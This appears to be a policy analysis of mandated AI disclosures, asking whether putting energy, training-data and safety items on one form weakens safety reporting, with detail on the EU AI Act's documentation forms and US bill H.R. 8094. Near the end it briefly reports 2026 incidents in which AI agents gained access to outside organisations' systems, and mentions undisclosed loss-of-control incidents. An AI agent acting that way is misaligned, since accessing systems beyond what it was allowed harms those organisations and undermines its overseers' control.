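# Energy, training-data and safety disclosures on one mandated AI form

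## What a combined AI disclosure is

A mandated AI disclosure is information that the law requires an AI model's developer to give in writing to someone outside the company. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have enacted or proposed requirements to disclose how much energy a model used, where its training data came from, and what harm it could do. Most of these requirements are in separate laws or documents. A combined disclosure is one form, report or label that covers at least two of the three subjects.

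Combining energy, training-data and safety disclosures on one form lets a developer file once and a reader look in one place. But it may weaken the safety disclosure, because the other two are easier to complete. A company can meter its electricity and compile its data sources from its own records, but there is no agreed unit for the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon or will act against its operators. This possible effect is called crowding out, meaning a fall in the quantity or quality of one kind of information, or of the work behind it, because a rule requires another kind beside it.

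### Who receives the information

A good deal of what AI developers must disclose never becomes public. California's AB 2013, in *Civil Code section 3111*, does require developers to post documentation about their training data on their own websites. But much of the information required by the EU AI Act does not go to the public. Providers of what the Act calls general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and be built into other companies' products, must document energy use for authorities who have to keep it confidential. Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation*, object that this leaves researchers, campaign groups and the public without the information. The government body receiving a disclosure also need not be an AI regulator. Weld (2026), in *AI Cos. Would Have To Disclose Training Under Bipartisan Bill*, reported on a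 US Senate bill that would require companies to tell the Copyright Office which copyrighted works they train on.

A downstream provider, meaning a company that builds a product on another company's model, needs to know what the model does badly and what it costs to run. Ebert and colleagues argue that information about energy use in operation would help such companies choose between models. One bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094), would get information to all of these recipients through public web pages, a confidential filing and a link from each derived model to the disclosure for its base model.

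The recipient affects how much a safety answer can contain. A regulator can read a full account of which requests got past a model's safeguards, but publishing that account would show attackers how to get past them too. A public safety answer may therefore lack detail more because of its audience than because it shares a form with an energy figure.

### Labels, forms and reports

A label is short, has the same layout for every product, and is meant for people choosing between products. Ebert and colleagues propose that model providers display an energy rating of one to five stars on their landing pages, like the ratings on refrigerators. They recommend the AI Energy Score, a benchmark that two of them help run. According to CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers*, the European Commission has adopted a similar label that rates larger data centres from A to G for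 energy and water efficiency. It does not rate the models run in them.

Unlike a form, a report is written in prose by the developer, who chooses much of what goes in and may need a hundred pages or more. The best-known reports are model cards and system cards, which AI companies publish when they release a model. In letters to eight AI companies, four US senators described these as "the closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models", according to the Office of Senator Katie Britt (*U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies to Improve*). But the cards are harder to compare than nutrition labels, which have fixed rows and units, because two system cards may not even cover the same tests.

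Long forms with fixed fields fall somewhere between a label and a report. They are too long for a shopper to read, but an official can easily check them for empty fields.

Space on a label is limited, so adding a row for energy may mean removing the one for safety. A report always has room for another chapter, but writers' time and readers' patience limit how much it can cover.

### Three kinds of item

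An item is a single question or field that a form requires the developer to complete. Items about energy, training data and safety are very different from one another.

California's AB 222, as it stood in spring 2025, included an energy item. It applied to models that took more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations by a computer) to develop. Developers would have had to calculate the total energy used to develop each model, in megawatt-hours, and the percentage of that energy generated in California (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 222*, 2025). They would have had to publish both numbers on their websites in a form comprehensible to "a natural person with ordinary cognitive abilities". The committee's own analysis illustrates the gap the bill was meant to fill, because its figure of 50 gigawatt-hours for training OpenAI's GPT-4 came from an article by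 an investment fund company.

The Sierra Club and other environmental organisations supported the bill. TechNet, a trade association, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. Climate researchers want figures for each model because a data centre's total hides the differences between models. Ebert and colleagues report that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, used on average 30 times as much energy as models without that ability. But the bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, argued for it chiefly on the basis of household electricity costs. Figures for each model are also harder to produce than they look, because someone has to decide what counts towards them. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Energy and resource efficiency* that the EU does not yet have detailed standards for documenting the energy efficiency of AI.

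Developers answer the training-data items with a description or a list. California's AB 2013 requires a high-level summary of the datasets behind a generative AI system. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025) says the summary's contents include the sources, the types of data, whether the data contain intellectual property or personal information, and the relevant dates. Training-data provenance means where the data came from and how the developer obtained it. Rights holders such as authors, musicians and actors want this information because many of them are suing AI developers or may do so. According to a Mondaq commentary on the California law, disclosure will make it easier to tell whether an AI system violates anyone's rights. That seems optimistic for a high-level summary, because a novelist who reads that a developer trained on "books" still does not know whether it trained on hers.

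To complete a safety item, a developer usually has to make an argument. For example, the law firm Alston & Bird explains that California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, along with transparency reports on their models. Safety researchers and advocacy groups are the main supporters of this kind of disclosure. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to the leaders of the US Senate with many co-signatories, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the research organisation FAR.AI and the Future of Life Institute. They complained that neither lawmakers nor the public have "any meaningful insight into what these models can do", or know whether companies keep their own safety commitments. They also asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent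 audits, so even an excellent safety item would give them only part of what they want.

"Safety" can cover very different risks, from chatbots that harm children to biological weapons. The four senators who compared system cards to nutrition labels were writing about chatbots that had reportedly encouraged suicidal thoughts and self-harm among children. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that the same senators brought forward an AI transparency bill in September 2026, which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce. On a form with a single safety box, child protection and catastrophic risk could compete for space, even before energy and data are considered.

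The variety of interests also helps explain why combined forms appeal to legislators. A press release on the site Capitol Releases names Americans for Responsible Innovation, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, and Mental Health America as endorsers of H.R. 8094. The bill includes something of interest to each of them, whereas a bill on catastrophic risk alone might have won the support of only one. Combining subjects could therefore help safety disclosure become law even if it later weakens the answers, and any fair test of combined forms has to allow for that. None of the three endorsers is an environmental group, and the bill covers computing power but has no energy item.

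### Two meanings of provenance

In AI policy, "provenance" and "label" can also refer to marks showing that AI made a particular text, image or recording. The AI Labeling Act of 2026, a US Senate bill, covers only this content provenance, and its requirements would not reveal what went into the model. Music Business Worldwide reports in *US senators revive bill that would force AI-generated audio, video and images* (2026) that the bill would require a visible notice on AI-generated content and a machine-readable record of which system made it and when. According to the Office of Senator Mark Warner, in *Warner, Schatz, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Provide More Transparency* (2026), the bill is meant to let people know when they are looking at AI-made content or talking to a chatbot.

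Model disclosures and labels on AI-made content are easy to confuse because the same people often deal with both. SAG-AFTRA backs the AI Labeling Act as well as H.R. 8094, and Greenberg Traurig's summary of Californian law puts training-data summaries and watermarks under a single heading. The EU's duties to mark AI-made content began to apply in August 2026, when *EU Announces New Rules On AI Transparency* (Dent, 2026) reported that the bloc's new transparency rules had become enforceable. Those duties concern a model's outputs and have no bearing on whether an energy item weakens a safety item.

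### Where combinations exist

No enacted law found as of early December 2026 puts energy, training data and safety together on one public label. The best evidence is a survey of eleven jurisdictions up to March 2026 by Ebert and colleagues. They found that only the EU has binding requirements to disclose the energy use of individual AI models, and that this information goes to authorities, not the public. Because a combined label would need a public energy figure, this finding rules out such a label in those jurisdictions as of March 2026. AB 2013 omits both energy and computing power.

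Later developments have not filled the gap. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted for the most powerful models cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Commission is exploring an energy and carbon label for general-purpose models, but MLex reports in *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* that it lacks a legal basis for one under the AI Act. The label would cover only energy and emissions, and a consultation described in Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* will inform its design.

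The evidence on crowding out therefore comes from partial combinations. The most important is in the European Union's Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily sign to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its Model Documentation Form covers both training data and energy use, while safety goes into a separate Model Report for the most capable models. H.R. 8094, which is still a bill, would put training data, risks and computing power into one disclosure. California has separate laws for training data and safety, which makes it useful for comparison.

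*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies from 0 to 100 on how much they voluntarily disclose about data, computing power, energy, risks and other topics. The average score was about 40. Outside AI, governments have for decades required cars, tyres and other products to carry labels that report several qualities at once, some easy to measure and some hard.

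### Four claims about crowding out

People who worry about crowding out may mean any of four failures, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. In all four, the safety information is worse than it would have been on a separate form. A vague safety paragraph next to an exact energy figure is weak evidence of crowding out, because the developer might have written the same paragraph on a form about safety alone.

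Drafters may omit items from a combined form because they are commercially sensitive at least as often as because they are difficult. Legislators who want a form that companies can complete and officials can check will favour questions answered with a number or a list, as many energy and data questions can be. Even so, energy figures have been cut from one bill and may be optional in some cases under a European code. CalMatters' page on *AB 222* (2025) shows that by July 2025 legislators had removed the model-energy figures from the bill and kept only provisions on data centres and electricity costs. A committee shelved the remaining bill in August. In Europe, a Member of the European Parliament complained to the European Ombudsman that the Code of Practice seems to excuse providers from recording energy use in some circumstances, and the Ombudswoman opened an inquiry.

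Even if the final form includes a safety item, developers may answer it badly. They could give the energy figure to three digits and fill the safety field with general assurances. Voluntary disclosures also complicate the simple version of this claim. Wan and colleagues found companies most secretive about training data, computing power and the use and impact of their models after release, and comparatively willing to publish risk evaluations. But the companies withheld details of their methods, often so many that outsiders could not repeat the tests. Counting completed fields would make safety disclosure look good, so a test of this claim has to assess the quality of the answers.

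It would be worse if developers did less safety work. When the same few people prepare the whole form, energy accounting takes time away from testing the model. This is more likely at a small developer with one compliance officer than at a company where a facilities team reads the meters and a separate team runs the safety evaluations. At the larger company, an energy item should take almost none of the evaluators' time. This claim is the hardest to check directly because outsiders see the finished documents but rarely the staff hours behind them.

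Readers may also overlook a safety answer even when it is complete and honest. Someone choosing between two chatbots can quickly rank them by stars but cannot rank two ten-page accounts of tests of whether they help with biological weapons, and may well judge the whole disclosure by the stars. Officials at the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, read such accounts as part of their job. This kind of crowding out is therefore mostly a danger for public labels, where it could happen even if drafters and developers had both done their work properly.

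## How the EU AI Act splits energy, training data and risk between documents

The EU AI Act puts energy use, training data and testing for severe risks into one technical file. The Code of Practice splits that file in two, and the Act separately requires a public summary of the training data. The provider of a leading model therefore prepares three documents, which go to different readers at different times.

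### What the Act requires

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, each provider must write technical documentation that the AI Office and national authorities can request. Providers must also give a shorter set of information to downstream providers, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content they used for training.

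artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* reproduces the minimum contents of the technical documentation. Section 1 of the annex covers all providers. They must describe the model's purpose and architecture, the type and origin of the training data, how they cleaned and filtered those data, the computation used in training, and the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A provider that does not know the energy consumption may work it out from the computing resources used. Section 2 adds items for models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Their providers must describe in detail how they evaluated the model, what results they got, and how they conducted any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Both sections describe the same set of documentation. A provider could therefore give the AI Office a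 single file with megawatt-hours, data sources and the results of biological-weapons tests.

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the extra duties in Article 55, which require providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. Most of these duties require safety work, whereas Article 53 requires a provider to document its energy use but not to reduce it. A company that neglected its safety tests to finish its paperwork would still breach Article 55.

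The information for downstream providers is narrower. The European Commission's *Annex XII* covers the type and provenance of the training data and how it was curated, but not energy or computation. A company choosing between two models therefore has no right under this annex to know which takes more electricity to run.

Open-source providers do not have to produce the technical documentation or the downstream information if their licence allows anyone to use, modify and distribute the model and they publish its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its architecture and information on its use. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A smaller open-source model may therefore have no energy record, although its provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary.

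| Document | Energy | Training data | Severe risk | Who sees it | Open-source models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Documentation Form | Yes | Yes | No | Authorities on request; downstream providers see some fields | Exempt, unless they have systemic risk |
| Public training-data summary | No | Yes | No | Everyone | Not exempt |
| Model Report | No | High-level description | Yes | AI Office; sometimes a shortened public version | Not exempt if they have systemic risk |

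### The Model Documentation Form

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani) sets out how signatories should meet the duties in Article 53. Signatories must have all the information in the Model Documentation Form on record when they put a model on the EU market. They can use their own format instead of the Form, but they cannot leave items out. They must keep the record up to date and retain old versions for ten years after the model's release on that market.

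Signatories send information from the Form to the AI Office only when it requests particular items. The Office must state its legal basis and purpose, and request only what is strictly necessary for its work. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office. Signatories are meant to give downstream providers their share without being asked, and normally have 14 days to answer any further questions from them. Both the authorities and the downstream providers must keep the information confidential. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of it, but does not oblige them to.

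Three boxes beside each item show whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. Some items have a precise version and a vague one. The AI Office can obtain the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) to two significant figures, while the other two groups get a range, such as 100 to 500 billion. The AI Office can also obtain the amount of training computation to two significant figures, but national authorities get only the order of magnitude and downstream providers get nothing.

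The *Model Documentation Form* begins with simple facts such as the model's name, release date and licence. It then contains descriptions of the model's architecture, intended uses and training process. The recommended length for the training description is 400 words.

The data section opens with tick boxes for whether the provider's data are text, images, audio or video. The provider then marks where the data came from: web crawling, private datasets from third parties, user data, publicly available datasets, synthetic data generated by another AI model, or other means of collection. Ticking these boxes should take a minute or two. The provider also gives the number of data points, such as tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

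Five narrative fields on data take more work:

- how the provider obtained and selected the data, including its rights to third-party data (300 words)
- the data's scope and main characteristics, such as subject, language and geography (200 words)
- how the provider cleaned and processed the data (300 words)
- how it looked for unsuitable sources, such as illegal content or unlawfully processed personal data (400 words)
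- how it looked for biases (200 words)

These recommended lengths add up to 1,400 words. Downstream providers see the tick boxes and the answer about processing, but not the other four answers.

Energy takes up much less space. The provider gives the energy used for training in megawatt-hours, measured or estimated, to at least two significant figures, and explains its method in about 100 words. Only the AI Office and national authorities can request these answers.

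The Form has no field for the energy used in inference, which means running the model after training. Instead, the provider reports how many operations the model needs for a benchmark task, and describes the task and the hardware. The Form's example is generating 100,000 tokens on 64 Nvidia A100 chips. According to a footnote, the Form covers only the part of inference energy use that depends on the model. This is reasonable, because the same model can run on efficient or wasteful equipment, but readers cannot convert the number of operations into electricity use without knowing more about the equipment. Providers also choose their own task, so two answers may not be comparable.

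Whether the Act covers inference energy is debatable. *AI, Climate, and Transparency*, a paper on the Act's climate provisions, treats its exclusion as one of the law's shortcomings and proposes an interpretation that would include it. In a footnote, Oliver and Bommasani count inference as part of the "energy consumption of the model" that Annex XI requires providers to document, but they settled for computation as a substitute.

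The recommended lengths for the whole Form total about 3,000 words. The data narratives account for nearly half of that and the energy method for about 3%, so the drafters did not let the energy item take space from the description of training data, which needs more explanation. Word counts are a poor guide to effort, however, since a provider that trains in several data centres may spend weeks collecting meter readings for its 100 words on energy.

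The Form has no field for the results of systemic-risk tests. The nearest items are those on unsuitable data and bias, and a link to the provider's acceptable use policy, none of which covers the model's capabilities. The Form appears to leave these results to another document, since Oliver and Bommasani state that the Safety and Security chapter of the Code handles Section 2 of Annex XI, where the Act lists evaluation results. For models without systemic risk, though, there is a gap. Under Article 53, every model's technical documentation should include "the results of its evaluation", but neither Section 1 of the annex nor the Form has such an item. The provider of a mid-sized model could therefore complete every field without reporting any test results.

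### The dispute over "N/A"

A provider can enter "N/A" for training energy if it cannot make an estimate because a computing or hardware supplier has not given it critical information. It must then say what kind of information is missing. Sergey Lagodinsky, the Member of the European Parliament who complained to the European Ombudsman about the Code's energy provisions, argues that this option violates the Act's binding text and makes the energy duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*).

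Lagodinsky has a point, because Annex XI lets a provider estimate its energy use but does not mention leaving the figure out. The Form already requires providers to tell the AI Office, on request, how many days of chip time they used and on which chips. A provider with that information can usually make at least a rough estimate of its energy use. Few providers could therefore justify "N/A" if the AI Office reads the exemption strictly, but any company that rents its computers could try it if the office reads the exemption loosely.

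The Commission replied to Lagodinsky that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate. The Ombudswoman asked the Commission to clarify that position and answer his specific concerns about energy, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* reports that she opened the inquiry on 19 February 2026 and requested a first meeting by 20 March. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* listed the inquiry as ongoing that spring. If the Commission is right about its powers, a practical drawback of putting many subjects into one instrument is that the Commission cannot fix one field of a form without calling the rest of the Code into question.

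### The public training-data summary

The public summary is the only one of the three documents that every provider must publish. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signing the Code is voluntary, but using the Commission's template for the summary is mandatory. Providers must post the summary on their websites by the time the model goes on the EU market, and include it wherever they distribute the model. If they train the model further on new data, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

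The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) divides the summary into general information, a list of data sources, and an account of how the provider dealt with copyright opt-outs and illegal content. In the general information section, a provider gives the size of its text data by ticking one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The largest dataset in the middle range could be 10,000 times the size of the smallest. The AI Office can request the same quantity to two significant figures through the Form.

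Providers must give less detail about sources that are more secret. They must name and link to any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type they used. For websites they scraped themselves, they must name the crawlers and list the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Smaller companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For data licensed from rights holders, providers only have to say that they have such licences and whether the licences cover text, images or something else. They have to name other private datasets only if the use of those datasets is already publicly known.

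The Commission defends these differences as a balance between transparency and trade secrets, and points out that rights holders who sold a licence already know about it. A newspaper can search the list for its own website, but the summary need not identify a little-known private collection of books. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped domains not on the list. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but will not check for individual works.

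The template has no items on energy or severe risk. The item closest to safety is a description of how the provider removed illegal material, such as child sexual abuse images, from the training data. The public therefore has a right to information about only one of the three subjects, and the EU rules can't be used to test whether an energy figure distracts readers from a safety answer.

### The Model Report

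Providers that sign the Code's Safety and Security chapter report on severe risk in the Model Report. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires one for each model with systemic risk, although a single report can cover closely related models. Signatories must write the report before they put the model on the market and give the AI Office access to it by the time of release, unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. Unlike the contents of the Form, the report must be provided without a request from the AI Office. A signatory acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but in the meantime it must provide an interim version that explains why it considers the risks acceptable.

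In the central part of the report, the signatory must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, state what safety margins remain, and name the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

The rest of the report gives the evidence for this justification. Signatories provide all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and explain how they ran and scored the tests and how they tried to bring out the model's full abilities. They must include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which can help an official see whether a low score reflects a safe model or a badly designed test. Signatories also describe their safeguards and the limits of those safeguards, attach available reports from independent evaluators,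 and outline how they expect to develop the model over the next six months. The chapter doesn't recommend word counts for any of this.

A Model Report also needs more updating than an energy figure for a finished training run. Signatories must revise it when something, such as a serious incident or a new ability in the model, substantially undermines their justification. For their most capable models, they must normally send the AI Office an updated version at least every six months.

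The report must include a high-level description of the training data, so data appear in all three documents. Only the Form has an energy item. The safety chapter lists the environment among the subjects signatories should consider when they look for possible systemic risks, so a provider could discuss its model's electricity demand there.

Two other provisions could affect crowding out. The safety chapter requires the signatory's management to oversee whether the people responsible for systemic risk have appropriate staff, money and computing power. The transparency chapter has no similar rule for the people who compile energy or data records. The difference gives safety teams some protection if a company is short of staff, although "appropriate" is open to wide interpretation. The second provision lets small and medium-sized companies, which have the fewest compliance staff, put less detail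 in their safety reports (Model Reports) to reflect their size and capacity.

Signatories must publish a summarised version of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment and the safeguards, but signatories can remove anything that would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish one if the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing reference model. The chapter does not name anyone other than the signatory to decide in advance whether publication is necessary. Many companies publish system cards anyway, but the Code does not guarantee that readers outside government will see any safety results.

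Signatories also keep more detailed records of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards, which the AI Office can request. The drafters put Section 2 of Annex XI in these records. The Act describes that section as the second half of one technical file, but signatories keep it as a separate set of papers under a separate chapter.

### What the EU arrangement can test

Evidence from the Form could show whether an energy item makes the training-data answers worse, or the reverse. It cannot show directly whether an energy item makes safety answers worse, because signatories report on safety separately, in the Model Report. A company that produced an excellent Model Report and a careful energy figure would show that one company can do both in separate documents, but it might have done just as well with a single document.

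Comparing the quality of the Form and the Model Report would not settle the matter either, because they differ in length, timing and whether the AI Office has to request them. Any of these differences could explain why one was better.

Companies that have not signed the Code may provide a better test. Article 53 allows them to show the Commission by other adequate means that they comply, and nothing in Annex XI prevents them from putting energy, data and evaluation results in one file. But the Act's confidentiality rules would apply to that file, so only officials could compare it with the separate documents that signatories produce.

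### The position in late 2026

The documentation duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying in September that in extreme cases the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Downstream providers can file a complaint if they think a model's technical documentation is inadequate, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

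Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish the training-data summary. If they cannot recover some of the information, or could do so only with disproportionate effort, they must state and justify the gaps. Many of these models may be out of use by the deadline.

EU legislators amended the AI Act in 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) reports that the Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028. It does not seem to have changed the documentation duties. The European Commission's online text of the Act, based on the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, marks passages that the Omnibus changed and marks none in Article 53.

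The Commission can also adopt a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, setting out how providers should measure computation and energy. In 2024 Kilian Gross, a head of unit at the AI Office, said the Commission could do this "once we have the methodology", as Euronews (2024) reported. It does not appear to have adopted such an act by early December 2026. That spring it was still gathering evidence through a consultation on measuring AI's energy use, which ran until 15 May, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). Digital Watch says the consultation covered the whole life of a model, from development to everyday use. Until a delegated act or a standard arrives, each provider chooses its own method and describes it in the Form, so the answers may not be comparable.

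The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says they concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, is a weaker source but describes requests to more than 30 providers on two tracks. The first covered the safety of the most advanced models. The second covered copyright and transparency, and its requests went especially to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published their training-data summaries.

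Some of the safety requests followed incidents that summer in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic gained access to outside organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says that the AI Office wrote to both companies after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

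None of these accounts mentions energy, though journalists may not have thought an energy question worth reporting. If the accounts are complete, the AI Office first used its new powers on safety, the hardest subject to measure, rather than on energy, which providers can report as a number. This is mild evidence against the idea that officials will neglect safety because energy figures are easier to check. It is only mild because, after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, the AI Office would probably have started with safety whatever was on its forms.

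## American bills and laws that combine these items or keep them apart

The nearest American equivalent of a combined public label is H.R. 8094, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026. Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced it in March 2026. An earlier bill of the same name, from December 2023, never reached a vote in the House (Werner, 2024, *Proposed AI Transparency Act Introduced by U.S. Representatives*).

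### The eight kinds of information in H.R. 8094

The bill does not contain a form. It would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, a year to write regulations in consultation with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and others. The regulations would apply 90 days after the FTC issued them, and the FTC would have to review them every year. They would have to cover eight kinds of information:

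1. where the training data came from, how the developer collected them, and whether it collects and keeps data from people using the model
2. the size and composition of the data, including demographic and language information
3. the developer's procedures for governing its data
4. the model's intended purposes, its foreseen limitations or risks, past edits, version, release date, the date at which its training data end, and procedures for monitoring and responding to incidents
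5. the languages it supports
6. efforts to bring the model into line with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a similar federally approved standard, or a company's own specification of how a model should behave
7. performance on public or industry-standard benchmarks, and the precautions the model takes with risky questions
8. the computing power used to train and operate the model

Three of these items are entirely about data, but none is entirely about severe risk. Foreseen risks share an item with the version number and release date, so a developer could write one sentence about the risks and still complete every item. The item on performance lists twelve subjects for risky questions, including medicine, elections, education, hiring, lending and cybersecurity, with biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons grouped as a single subject. A company could therefore write at length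 about loan advice and briefly about weapons, letting one kind of safety information crowd out another.

The same item suits chatbots better than agents, because it concerns models that might give "inaccurate or harmful information", and an agent that breaks into another company's systems has not given anyone information. The developer would have to describe its procedures for responding to such an incident, but not necessarily the incident itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which endorses the bill, and its co-signatories complained in their September letter to the Senate that companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. H.R. 8094 would probably do little to make companies disclose those incidents, because it applies to companies that provide use of a model or services from it.

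Severe risk does not seem to have been the sponsors' main concern. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026) presents the bill as useful to consumers and to artists who want to know about training data. Beyer's examples of harm are rejected housing or loan applications and faulty medical decisions. National security is also mentioned, but the bill's long title refers only to training data and algorithms. If the weapons item is thin, that may be because the sponsors cared more about other things, and their priorities might have been the same in a separate bill.

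The final item covers computing power, not energy, and FedScoop also describes it that way. Like the operation count on the EU's Form, it would not show how much electricity a model used. The largest developers should be able to report computing power with little effort, since they already need to count their operations to know whether they have crossed one of the bill's thresholds. Computing power for operating a model is harder to state precisely because it grows with every use, and the bill does not specify a unit or a period.

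### Which models the bill covers

A foundation model under H.R. 8094 is one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, generally with at least a billion parameters. The bill covers a company that provides such a model if any of the following is true:

- the model performs very well, or someone could easily modify it to perform very well, at tasks that pose a significant risk to security, public health, civil rights or certain other interests
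- it has more than 10 million monthly users in total, including users of other companies' products that run on it
- people download it more than 10 million times a month
- its training, including later fine-tuning by the company, took more than 10^26 operations

The last threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The thresholds for users and downloads are unrelated to danger, so the developer of a popular but weak model would have to answer the same items as the developer of the most capable one. The weak model's developer would have little to say about nuclear weapons and might copy a standard paragraph. If many developers did this, readers would find it harder to notice when the developer of a dangerous model had done the same.

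H.R. 8094 exempts fully open-source models, however capable they are. The EU's open-source exemption from technical documentation, by contrast, doesn't cover models with systemic risk. H.R. 8094 doesn't define "fully open-source", so the FTC would have to decide whether a model qualifies when its developer publishes the weights but not the training data, as many companies do.

### Publication and enforcement

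Companies would publish the disclosure on their own websites in a "human-readable and consumer-friendly format". The FTC would display substantially similar information on a central website in a machine-readable format, so that researchers could compare many models. Some information would go only to the FTC, including anything that would compromise a model's cybersecurity. The bill does not require ratings or set the length or order of the answers, so the FTC could design a short form like a nutrition label or a long, detailed one like a tax return.

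A company that broke the regulations would face the existing penalties for unfair or deceptive practices, and the bill creates no new ones, according to Alston & Bird. The FTC would have to give a company at least 14 days' notice that the law covered it before taking action. The FTC has long judged whether advertisements mislead people, but judging whether a weapons evaluation was any good takes different expertise. The bill requires it to consult NIST when it writes and updates the rules, but not when it checks a company's answers. Without that help, an inspector could spot a missing data summary more easily than a weak safety argument.

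Small and new businesses would get a three-month grace period from penalties, sample guidance, a template, and several meetings with a technically proficient official. These are the companies where paperwork is most likely to take time away from testing.

### System cards and redactions

Under H.R. 8094, the FTC must let companies comply with some or all of the Act by publishing the required information in a larger document, such as a system card or model card. Large developers already write these cards, so this option would spare their safety staff from condensing the same test results for a second document. A federal form would then be less likely to take time away from safety work.

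Readers would have a harder time finding information. Someone who wanted to know how a model handles medical questions might have to search a hundred pages, and two companies could put the answer in different chapters. The bill also leaves the FTC to decide whether a company that relies on its card must still supply data for the central website. If it must, someone will have to choose how much of the card's account of risk to include in the short version.

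The bill also lets companies redact what they need to in order to protect public safety, national security, or the security of the company or model, or to comply with federal law. They must briefly identify and justify each redaction. These grounds apply to risk answers much more often than to the others. For example, a developer could reasonably redact the requests that got past its safeguards against biological weapons, but it would struggle to justify redacting a list of supported languages. Trade secrecy is not one of the grounds, so a company could not redact a data source merely to keep it from competitors, although the bill requires only a summary of sources.

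Redactions would probably leave the published safety answers with the most gaps, even if every developer had taken great care over them. Anyone comparing the length of answers to look for crowding out would have to allow for this first. The redaction rule also applies to what companies submit to the FTC, whereas signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must normally give the AI Office an unredacted Model Report. An American official could therefore see the same gaps as the public, with only a brief justification for judging whether the missing text was dangerous or embarrassing.

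### The Senate's AI Systems Transparency Act

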